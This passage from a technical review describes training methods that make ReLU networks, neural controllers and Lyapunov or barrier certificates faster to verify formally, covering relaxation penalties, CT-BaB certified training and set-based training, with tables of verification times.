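
Raising β above 3 continued to speed up verification but did not increase the number of images the verifier proved. This test used only 50 verification tasks, and all the networks came from a single random seed.

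The two kinds of loss also work together. On the largest MNIST network at ε = 0.2, training with the ReLU-stability loss and then adding behaviour consistency raised the share of images proved from 1.5% to 88.5%, compared with 46% for behaviour consistency alone. The combination lowered accuracy by half a point on MNIST but by 7.5 points on Fashion-MNIST.

### Fewer binary variables and a tighter relaxation

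Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, studies networks that stand in for a function that is expensive to compute. An optimiser then searches for the network's best input by solving a mixed-integer program. As in the verifier that Xiao and colleagues used, each undecided neuron needs a binary variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The neuron's output y must satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and

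y ≤ u·a,

y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. For the example neuron at z = 0, setting a = 0.4 allows an output of 0.12, the same error as the straight line gave. The relaxation gets looser as u and −l grow. The solving time therefore depends on both the looseness of the relaxation and the number of binary variables, and Tsay designs a penalty for each.

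The width penalty is the average of u − l over all hidden neurons. The distance penalty averages the smaller of u and −l over the same neurons, counting a decided neuron as zero. For the range −0.2 to 0.3, the width is 0.5 and the distance is 0.2. Raising the bias by 0.25 brings the distance to zero but leaves the width unchanged. Like the region penalty, both penalties can fall when training rescales a neuron's weights without deciding the neuron.

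The gap penalty measures the looseness directly. At a training input, it compares the network's true output with the lowest or highest output that the relaxed program allows. Each comparison requires solving a linear program, whose solution also gives most of the gradient. The gradient calculation treats l and u as constants, and adding the width penalty roughly makes up for ignoring how they change.

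The next table gives results for a network with five layers of 25 neurons that approximates the Ackley function, a test function with many local minima. Every penalty had a weight of 0.0001, and the solver had a time limit of 1,800 seconds.

| Penalty | Undecided neurons | Relaxation gap | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 778 | over 1,800 |
| ReLU-stability loss | 124.5 | 741 | over 1,800 |
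| Distance | 101.2 | 12.7 | 492 |
| Width | 99.3 | 8.5 | 470 |
| Gap | 125 | 0.02 | 592 |
| Width and gap | 99.8 | 0.00 | 2.5 |

The network trained with the width penalty alone took 470 seconds to solve, while the one trained with both the width and gap penalties took 2.5 seconds, although the two had almost the same number of undecided neurons. A tight relaxation alone did not make the network quick to solve either. With only the gap penalty, all 125 neurons were undecided and the solver needed 592 seconds. At this weight, the networks trained with Tsay's penalties were on average at least as accurate as the unpenalised one across the three two-variable test functions.

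The ReLU-stability loss achieved almost nothing here, and Tsay suggests that its gradient is too weak. The formula supports this. For a neuron that ranges from −2 to 3, 1 + u·l is −5, where tanh is almost flat. The gradient with respect to u is then about 250 times smaller than for a range of −0.2 to 0.3. Wide ranges are likely when the bounds must cover a function's whole domain rather than the region around one image.

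Training with the width and gap penalties took about ten times as long, or roughly 1,000 extra seconds for a five-layer network. This offsets more than half of the 1,800 seconds saved on the first solve, but doesn't reduce the savings on later solves. The width penalty alone adds much less time, making training take 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as the original.

Tsay also tested a planning problem, choosing which of 50 facilities to open before customer demand is known. With a width penalty of 0.01, the five-layer network had 19 undecided neurons instead of 125. The solve time fell from 702 seconds to 0.19, and the prediction error also fell slightly. A strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights let the solver finish a three-layer network in 0.03 seconds, but the short solve time was of little use because the network's output had become almost constant and its error was about ten times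 the original.

### Neighbourhoods of data points and the safety boundary

The region penalty also pushes a network towards similar activation patterns, but it compares different pairs of states. Stated exactly, the two aims are:

- **Fewer undecided neurons:** for each data point x and every x′ within ε of it, each neuron is in the same state at x′ as at x.
- **Fewer boundary regions:** for any two states x and y on the safety boundary and in the same group, each neuron is in the same state at y as at x.

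Training for fewer undecided neurons lets the pattern change freely from one data point to the next, but not within ε of any of them, in any direction. The region penalty can compare states that are far apart, but it ignores kinks away from the boundary. (In *SEEV*, Zhang and colleagues call a neuron "unstable" only at states where its sum is exactly zero, a narrower use of the word than in the work on classifiers.)

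The diamond b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| can meet the neighbourhood aim without meeting the boundary aim. If one data point lies at the middle of each edge, (±0.5, ±0.5), and ε = 0.1, neither x₁ nor x₂ changes sign within any of the four neighbourhoods, so no neuron is undecided. But if all four points are in one group, the boundary aim fails because each edge has its own pattern.

The function b(x) = 1 − x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − 1.05) does the reverse. Its safety boundary is the line x₁ = 1, where the neuron is always off, so there is a single boundary region. But within 0.1 of the boundary state (1, 0), the neuron's sum ranges from −0.15 to 0.05, so the neuron is undecided.

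In this second case, SEEV's verifier, which follows the boundary, would visit one region and skip the nearby kink. The 2023 verifier would have to check two activation patterns in a box of that size. Training for fewer undecided neurons could therefore help verifiers that work through boxes, including the 2023 one, which the region penalty might barely speed up. Nobody appears to have timed a box-based verifier on networks trained this way.

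Barrier functions also limit how far training can reduce undecided neurons, because they need a guarantee along their entire boundary. If overlapping neighbourhoods covered a connected boundary and none had an undecided neuron, they would all share one pattern, and the boundary could not enclose a bounded set. Some neurons must therefore stay undecided somewhere, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this would ruin the barrier function. Image classifiers do not face this limit because their guarantees usually cover separate neighbourhoods around individual images, and each neighbourhood can have its own pattern.

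### No published test on controllers

The measurements for the ReLU-stability loss and behaviour consistency come from image classifiers, and Tsay's come from surrogate models. There appears to be no published test of any of these losses on a neural controller. Xiao and colleagues expect their method to help with properties other than robustness, but they did not test any.

Tsay's penalties seem the easiest to transfer to controllers, because Ledesma Martin and Pauli's controller verifier also solves mixed-integer programs of this kind. The penalties may help less there, because the verifier first divides the state space into cells. With only a few state variables, the cells can be small enough that many neurons are decided without special training.

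Suitable test networks already exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with a controller and Lyapunov function for a planar quadrotor. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, so ReLU is the only nonlinearity and a verifier could count every undecided neuron. The benchmark's networks were trained to be easy to verify, but the training method, from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), uses guaranteed bounds on the output instead of penalising undecided neurons.

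## Training so that the verifier's bounds come out tight

Undecided neurons slow down a bound-based verifier mainly by loosening its bounds on the property it has to prove. Three training methods target those bounds more directly, and each follows the verifier more closely than the one before it.

### How a true property can fail

The function V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two neurons and equals |x|. If a controller halves x at every step, V decreases at each step unless x is already at the target, x = 0, because V(x) − V(x/2) = |x|/2. A verifier has to prove that this difference is never negative for x between −1 and 1.

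Interval arithmetic bounds both neurons' outputs between 0 and 1 at x, so V(x) lies between 0 and 2. At x/2, both outputs lie between 0 and 0.5, so V(x/2) lies between 0 and 1. The lower limit on V(x) − V(x/2) is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the verifier cannot prove the property. The calculation combines V(0) with a value of V(x/2) that no x in the range produces.

Splitting the range at zero helps, but not enough. For x between 0 and 1, V(x) is at least 0 and V(x/2) is at most 0.5, so the lower bound on V(x) − V(x/2) is −0.5. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both values coming from the same x. Halving again produces a piece from 0.5 to 1, which passes because V(x) ≥ 0.5 and V(x/2) ≤ 0.5, and a piece from 0 to 0.5, which fails and needs another split. After ten such halvings on each side, the verifier has computed 43 sets of bounds and still has not proved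 the property within 0.001 of the target. It would never finish, which helps explain why Lyapunov verifiers often skip a small area around the target.

The linear bounds in alpha-beta-CROWN do better because they are formulas in x instead of plain ranges. Between −1 and 1, either neuron can be active or inactive, and the best linear bound gives a limit of −0.5, so the proof fails. Between 0 and 1, the bounds are exactly V(x) = x and V(x/2) = x/2. Their difference is x/2, so the proof succeeds there. The whole proof needs only three sets of bounds. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, computing one set takes about as long as computing a gradient.

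Halving every variable at once quickly multiplies the number of boxes, so alpha-beta-CROWN halves one variable at a time. It can pick the longest side of the box, but it usually does better by multiplying each side's length by the slope of the lower bound in that direction and picking the side with the largest product. If the lower bound is 0.1x₁ + 2x₂ and the box is 1 wide and 0.2 high, the products are 0.1 and 0.4, so the verifier halves the shorter side.

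Rewriting the formula can also tighten the bounds, without any splitting. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, give an example in which an expression must never be positive. Interval arithmetic bounds the usual form of the expression between −5.75 and 1.5. It bounds an algebraically equal form, in which the variables appear fewer times, between −5 and 0, which proves the property. Fewer appearances help because interval arithmetic treats each one as a separate variable, so it allows combinations in which the same variable has different values in different places.

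### Distilling a smoother controller

A controller whose output changes slowly with the state is easier to bound, because its output cannot vary much within a box of states. If two states are a distance d apart, their outputs differ by at most L·d, where L is the controller's Lipschitz constant.

*ReachNN* (2019) describes a verifier that replaces the network with a polynomial plus an error bound proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant, L. When a controller had a large L, the remedy was to train a new network on its inputs and outputs, with a penalty on the product of the layers' weight norms, which is an upper bound on L.

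*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from two existing controllers for each system. It uses reinforcement learning to find how much weight to give each controller at each state, and the weighted sum becomes the control input. This mixture works well in simulation, but it contains several controllers and an extra network, and no available tool could verify it. *Cocktail* therefore distils the mixture by training a single student network to imitate its outputs.

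A random share of the training steps shift the state slightly in the direction that most increases the student's error. The student must still produce the mixture's output for the original state, so it learns to respond similarly at neighbouring states. A penalty on the squared weights lowers L further. A plain student trained without either measure served as a comparison.

| System | State variables | L, plain | L, smoothed | Safe starts, plain | Safe starts, smoothed | Energy, plain | Energy, smoothed |
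|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 2 | 20.5 | 7.6 | 98.4% | 98.8% | 94.6 | 86.2 |
| Polynomial system | 3 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 126.1 | 72.5 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 29.0 | 27.7 |

Safe starts are those, out of 500 random starting states, from which the simulated system stayed safe. Smoothing changed the number of safe starts by at most seven and slightly reduced the control energy. The original controllers were safe from only 79% to 91% of starts, and most of the improvement over them came from mixing them. Smoothing mattered more when an adversary disturbed the measured state. Under that disturbance, the smoothed student on the polynomial system was safe from 98.2% of starts, compared with 91.6% for the plain student.

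The difference in verification time was much larger. For the oscillator, computing a set that the system never leaves took about 11 hours for the plain student and 32 minutes for the smoothed one, a factor of 20. The plain student's set was also smaller, even though the verifier used higher-order polynomials to compute it. If the number of boxes is proportional to L², as expected with two variables, the lower L explains a factor of about seven. The simpler polynomials used for the smoothed student may account for the rest.

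On the polynomial system, the verifier crashed with a memory fault after computing 12 steps for the plain student. With the smoothed student, it completed all 15 steps within minutes. The resulting proof covers only those 15 steps, from a starting box that fills one four-millionth of the permitted region. Wang, Huang and colleagues report no formal check for the cart and pole.

They do not report training times either, but smoothing adds little work, mainly one extra gradient per shifted state. Both students also need the same mixture. Most of the ten hours saved on the oscillator is therefore probably a net saving.

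The student loses the ability to react sharply. The permitted region of the polynomial system is a cube with a diagonal of 1.73, so with L = 7.1 the student's output can change by at most about 12 across it. If that output is the control input itself, it cannot span the actuator's full range of 20, from −10 to 10. The student was still safe from 99% of starts, so it did not need the full range here, but the limit could be a problem in a task that requires switching between full thrust in opposite directions. A low L also does not guarantee good control. The controller with the lowest L in these experiments, 0.72, was one of the originals, and it was safe from only 88.6% of starts.

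The smoothing also does not use the verifier's own calculations. *BernBRS* (2026) comes closer to doing so. It trains a controller by reinforcement learning, with a loss that includes the width of the interval-arithmetic bounds on the action over a small box around each observation. This favours tight bounds, but the loss does not refer to the safety property that the bounds are meant to prove.

### Putting the verifier's bounds into the loss

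Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, train on the property itself. Their method, CT-BaB, trains a controller and a Lyapunov function V together for a system that moves in discrete steps. It studies a large box of states and tries to certify the part of it where V(x) < ρ. From each state x in that part, the next state y must lie in the box, and V must fall by at least a fixed proportion κ. The method combines these requirements into one number,

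g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(y) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + E(y)},

where E(y) measures how far y lies outside the box. The property holds at x if g(x) ≤ 0. When V(x) ≥ ρ, the first term is already zero or negative, so nothing else has to be proved there.

The program divides the large box into smaller ones and computes a guaranteed upper limit on g for each, mostly with CROWN. These limits come from ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so the program can differentiate them and use them in training. If G is the limit for one box, the main part of the loss is

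the mean over boxes of max(0, G + ε),

with ε = 0.0001. When a box contributes zero, the property is proved throughout that box.

The loss has two more terms. The first penalises any violation at the worst state that a ten-step gradient search finds in each box. The second applies when too few random samples have V(x) < ρ, and pushes V down at samples outside the region. Without it, training could satisfy the Lyapunov condition by shrinking the certified region to almost nothing.

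The earlier two-neuron example shows how such a loss changes a controller. Suppose the controller moves x to ax and, for simplicity, the verifier uses interval arithmetic. On the box from 0.5 to 1, it finds V(x) ≥ 0.5 and V(ax) ≤ a, which shows only that V rises by at most a − 0.5. With a = 0.6 this limit is 0.1, so the box fails verification even though V falls by 40% at every state. Training can fix this by lowering a to 0.5.

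Splitting the box at 0.75 also works. With a = 0.6, the limits on the two halves are −0.05 and −0.15, so both pass. Splitting adds a box to process but doesn't change the controller. Training avoids the extra box, but the controller then acts more strongly than stability requires. CT-BaB combines splitting with training.

The program begins splitting boxes after 100 training steps. When a box is hard to certify, the program halves it along the variable that improves the loss most and replaces it with the two halves in the training data. In an invented example, halving the position range gives limits of 0.25 and 0.20, while halving the speed range gives 0.05 and −0.10, so the program halves the speed range.

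For a planar quadrotor, the training data grew from 46,336 boxes to 29 million. By the end of training, 95.6% of them passed without further splitting, but about 1.3 million did not, so alpha-beta-CROWN still had to complete the proof. It normally starts from the undivided box, but Shi and colleagues modified it to load the boxes from training.

### Verification time saved and training time added

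The next table compares CT-BaB with a counterexample-based method that Lujie Yang and colleagues published in 2024. Both use the same network designs and verifier. In the rows marked "sensors only", the controller does not see the full state, so another network estimates it and the verifier must also account for the estimation errors. The totals include training, and those for CT-BaB use loaded boxes. The last column gives the volume of CT-BaB's certified region divided by that of the counterexample-based method.

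| System | Variables | Verification, counterexamples | Verification, CT-BaB | Verification, CT-BaB with loaded boxes | Total, counterexamples | Total, CT-BaB | Region ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 min | 1.7 min | 2.1 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 min | 3.4 min | 1.1 |
| Pendulum, sensors only | 4 | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 min | 11.9 min | 2.0 |
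| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 1.24 h | 1.51 h | 16.5 |
| Quadrotor, sensors only | 8 | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 9.02 h | 2.8 h | 164 |

On the six-variable quadrotor, the new training made verification about 27 times as fast, and loading the boxes made it another three times as fast. But training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes. The longer training added about 82 minutes and the faster verification saved about 65, so the total time went up. In return, the certified region was much larger.

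The eight-variable result depends on loading the boxes produced during training into the verifier. Without them, verification had not finished after 12 hours, while verifying the network trained on counterexamples took 8.9 hours. The two jobs were not equally hard, because CT-BaB's certified region was much larger. With the boxes loaded, verification took 0.8 hours. Part of this reduction comes from box splitting already done during training, but total time still fell by more than six hours. The verifier visited 2.7 billion boxes for this system, compared with 154 million for the six-variable one.

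The region grows less along each variable than the volume ratios suggest. A 164-fold increase in volume in eight dimensions is equivalent to stretching the region by a factor of 1.9 in each. For the six-variable quadrotor, the equivalent factor is 1.6.

The certified region fills about 88% of the box under study for the pendulum, 1% for the six-variable quadrotor and 0.1% for the eight-variable one. Geometry explains some of this decline. On both quadrotors V is a quadratic function, so the region is an ellipsoid, and the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a box fills only 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight.

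The quadratic V also limits expressiveness, and only the pendulum and path-tracking systems used a neural Lyapunov function instead. The controllers had eight neurons in each hidden layer. Shi and colleagues took these designs from the earlier work, which keeps the comparison fair but doesn't show how CT-BaB would perform with larger networks. They name the systems' low dimension as a limitation and suggest splitting on the neurons' internal values as well as on the state.

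### Keeping counterexamples in the loss

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* reports that training on counterexamples alone often needs a specially chosen starting point and may produce a network that is hard to verify. CT-BaB works from random starting weights, while earlier methods had to begin with a classical linear controller.

The tutorial still recommends counterexamples as an "added empirical guard" alongside the bounds. A counterexample is a real violation, whereas a failed bound may only mean that the bound is loose. Small boxes also make counterexamples easier to find, because each search covers less space. The tutorial says that certified training made the quadrotor network five times as fast to verify. This matches an earlier version of the CT-BaB experiments, in which verification took 11.5 minutes.

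*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) is more critical, arguing that certified and adversarial training are often too conservative or give no formal guarantee. It favours counterexample loops that include a verifier. A network straight out of training does lack a guarantee, since some boxes still fail, but Shi and colleagues always finish with a full verifier run. The example with a = 0.5 shows how training on bounds can be conservative. In the measured systems, however, CT-BaB certified larger regions than the counterexample-based method despite any conservatism.

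### A loss of zero as the proof

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that continues training until no failing piece is left. It trains only the certificate, for a system whose dynamics are already fixed. The certificate B has the opposite sign to the barrier function b. B must be positive at unsafe states, at most zero at starting states, and falling wherever B(x) = 0.

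The loss is the sum of three terms:

- max(0, ε − the lower limit on B over the unsafe states)
- max(0, the upper limit on B over the starting states)
- max(0, ε + the upper limit on B′), added up over pieces that cover every state where B(x) = 0

All three terms use guaranteed bounds, so a total of exactly zero proves that the system is safe. Training can then stop without a separate verifier call.

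The method computes the limits with zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and some directions along which a point can move. In one dimension, the range from 0.5 to 1 is x = 0.75 + 0.25β, with β between −1 and 1, so x/2 = 0.375 + 0.125β. In the two-neuron example, V(x) − V(x/2) is then 0.375 + 0.125β, which is at least 0.25. Both values depend on the same β because they come from the same x, a link that interval arithmetic loses.

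### Enclosing the zero level set

The zero level set, where B(x) = 0, moves whenever training changes the weights, so the program has to enclose it again at every training step.

Suppose a piece covers x from −2 to 2, written as x = 2β, and propagation through the network gives

B = 0.5 + 2β + 0.3γ.

Here γ also lies between −1 and 1, and accounts for the error from approximating the neurons. For B to be zero, 2β must equal −0.5 − 0.3γ, so β must lie between −0.4 and −0.1. Any zero in this piece is therefore between x = −0.8 and x = −0.2, and the program can skip the rest. If no β between −1 and 1 could make B zero, the program would have discarded the whole piece.

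The program then splits the remaining pieces and repeats the process, which gives a tighter enclosure. For each final piece, it works backwards through the network to bound the gradient of B, bounds the dynamics separately, and multiplies the two sets of bounds to get limits on B′.

An implementation has to return exactly the weights for which the loss was zero. The published algorithm updates the weights once more after computing the loss. Plain gradient descent would leave them unchanged, because the gradient is then zero. But the experiments use Adam, an optimiser whose momentum can keep changing the weights for a while after the gradient reaches zero.

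### Comparison with FOSSIL and SynNBC

Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared set-based training with FOSSIL and SynNBC, two tools that alternate training and verification, on 13 problems with ten random starts each. Set-based training succeeded in every run. It was faster than FOSSIL on nine problems and slower on four. SynNBC solved only five problems, partly because it requires polynomial dynamics, and set-based training was faster on three of those five.

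The table shows eight of the problems. All figures are averages.

| Problem | State variables | Set-based epochs | Set-based time (s) | FOSSIL cycles | FOSSIL time (s) | SynNBC time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 25 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Linear | 6 | 3,187 | 3.1 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 6.3 |
| Linear | 8 | 643 | 1.0 | 17.4 | 47.7 | 25.6 |
| Darboux | 2 | 1,028 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 5.7 | not solved |
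| Polynomial | 2 | 235 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Polynomial | 3 | 40 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Exponential | 2 | 1,799 | 19.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | not solved |
| Sine-based | 9 | 399 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | not solved |

An epoch of set-based training is one update of the weights, including all the bounds, whereas a FOSSIL cycle can contain up to 1,000 epochs of ordinary training as well as a verifier call. Kranzlmüller and colleagues call a direct comparison of epochs and cycles "ill-defined", yet they also take the counts as confirmation of their speed-up. The counts can mislead. On the exponential problem, FOSSIL needed about one cycle and a tenth of a second, while set-based training took 19 seconds.

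Total time is the better measure because it includes both training and verification. On the eight-variable linear problem, the total fell from 47.7 seconds with FOSSIL to 1.0 second, even though FOSSIL ran on a faster computer, and FOSSIL succeeded in only 80% of runs. The method eliminated far more work there than it shifted into training. On the exponential problem, bounding the whole zero level set at every step made the total about 190 times as long.

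On the sine-based problems, which have three to nine variables, FOSSIL's first candidate always passed verification. The new method therefore had no repeated cycles to eliminate, and it saved about half a second per problem.

### What the proof by training gives up

For eight of the 13 problems, including every one with more than three variables, the set-based certificate was a single linear layer, B(x) = w·x + c. Such a function has a flat zero level set and a constant gradient, so the bounds have little looseness to remove. The results for up to nine variables therefore provide little evidence of how the method scales when certificates need curved or bent boundaries.

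Kranzlmüller and colleagues also tried larger networks on the four-variable linear problem. The linear certificate succeeded in all ten runs and took 0.6 seconds. With the same settings, a network with one hidden layer of eight neurons took 47 seconds and succeeded in four of ten. Enclosing the zero level set more finely raised the number of successful runs to nine. With two hidden layers of five neurons, the best setting succeeded in half the runs and took 440 seconds on average.

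Some problems do need the larger networks. On the exponential problem, the linear certificate never succeeded within 10,000 epochs. With the best setting tested, the network with two hidden layers succeeded in nine of ten runs and took about 12 seconds.

The time per training step grows with the square of the layer width and linearly with the number of pieces. Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe this as polynomial complexity and argue that it lets the method scale. But the number of pieces can itself grow exponentially with the number of variables. In the problems with six or more variables, they split along only two variables.

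*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the same principle to systems with random disturbances, where a loss of zero again proves that the certificate is valid. The paper also shows that, for a suitable certificate, the loss approaches zero as the pieces get smaller. Loose bounds alone therefore need not prevent a proof if the pieces can be made small enough, but the result does not limit how many pieces the proof may require.

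Harapanahalli and colleagues also train a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables. If their loss is zero or negative, the property is proved for the whole box without splitting it. Training took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation. The rewritten formula from their interval example helps make this possible. At each step the program checks 2ⁿ combinations of signs for n variables, which is 1,024 for this quadrotor but over a million for twenty variables.

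The property, contraction, is also different. It means that trajectories get closer together while they stay inside the box. The proof does not show that they stay there, so a safety guarantee would need a separate argument.
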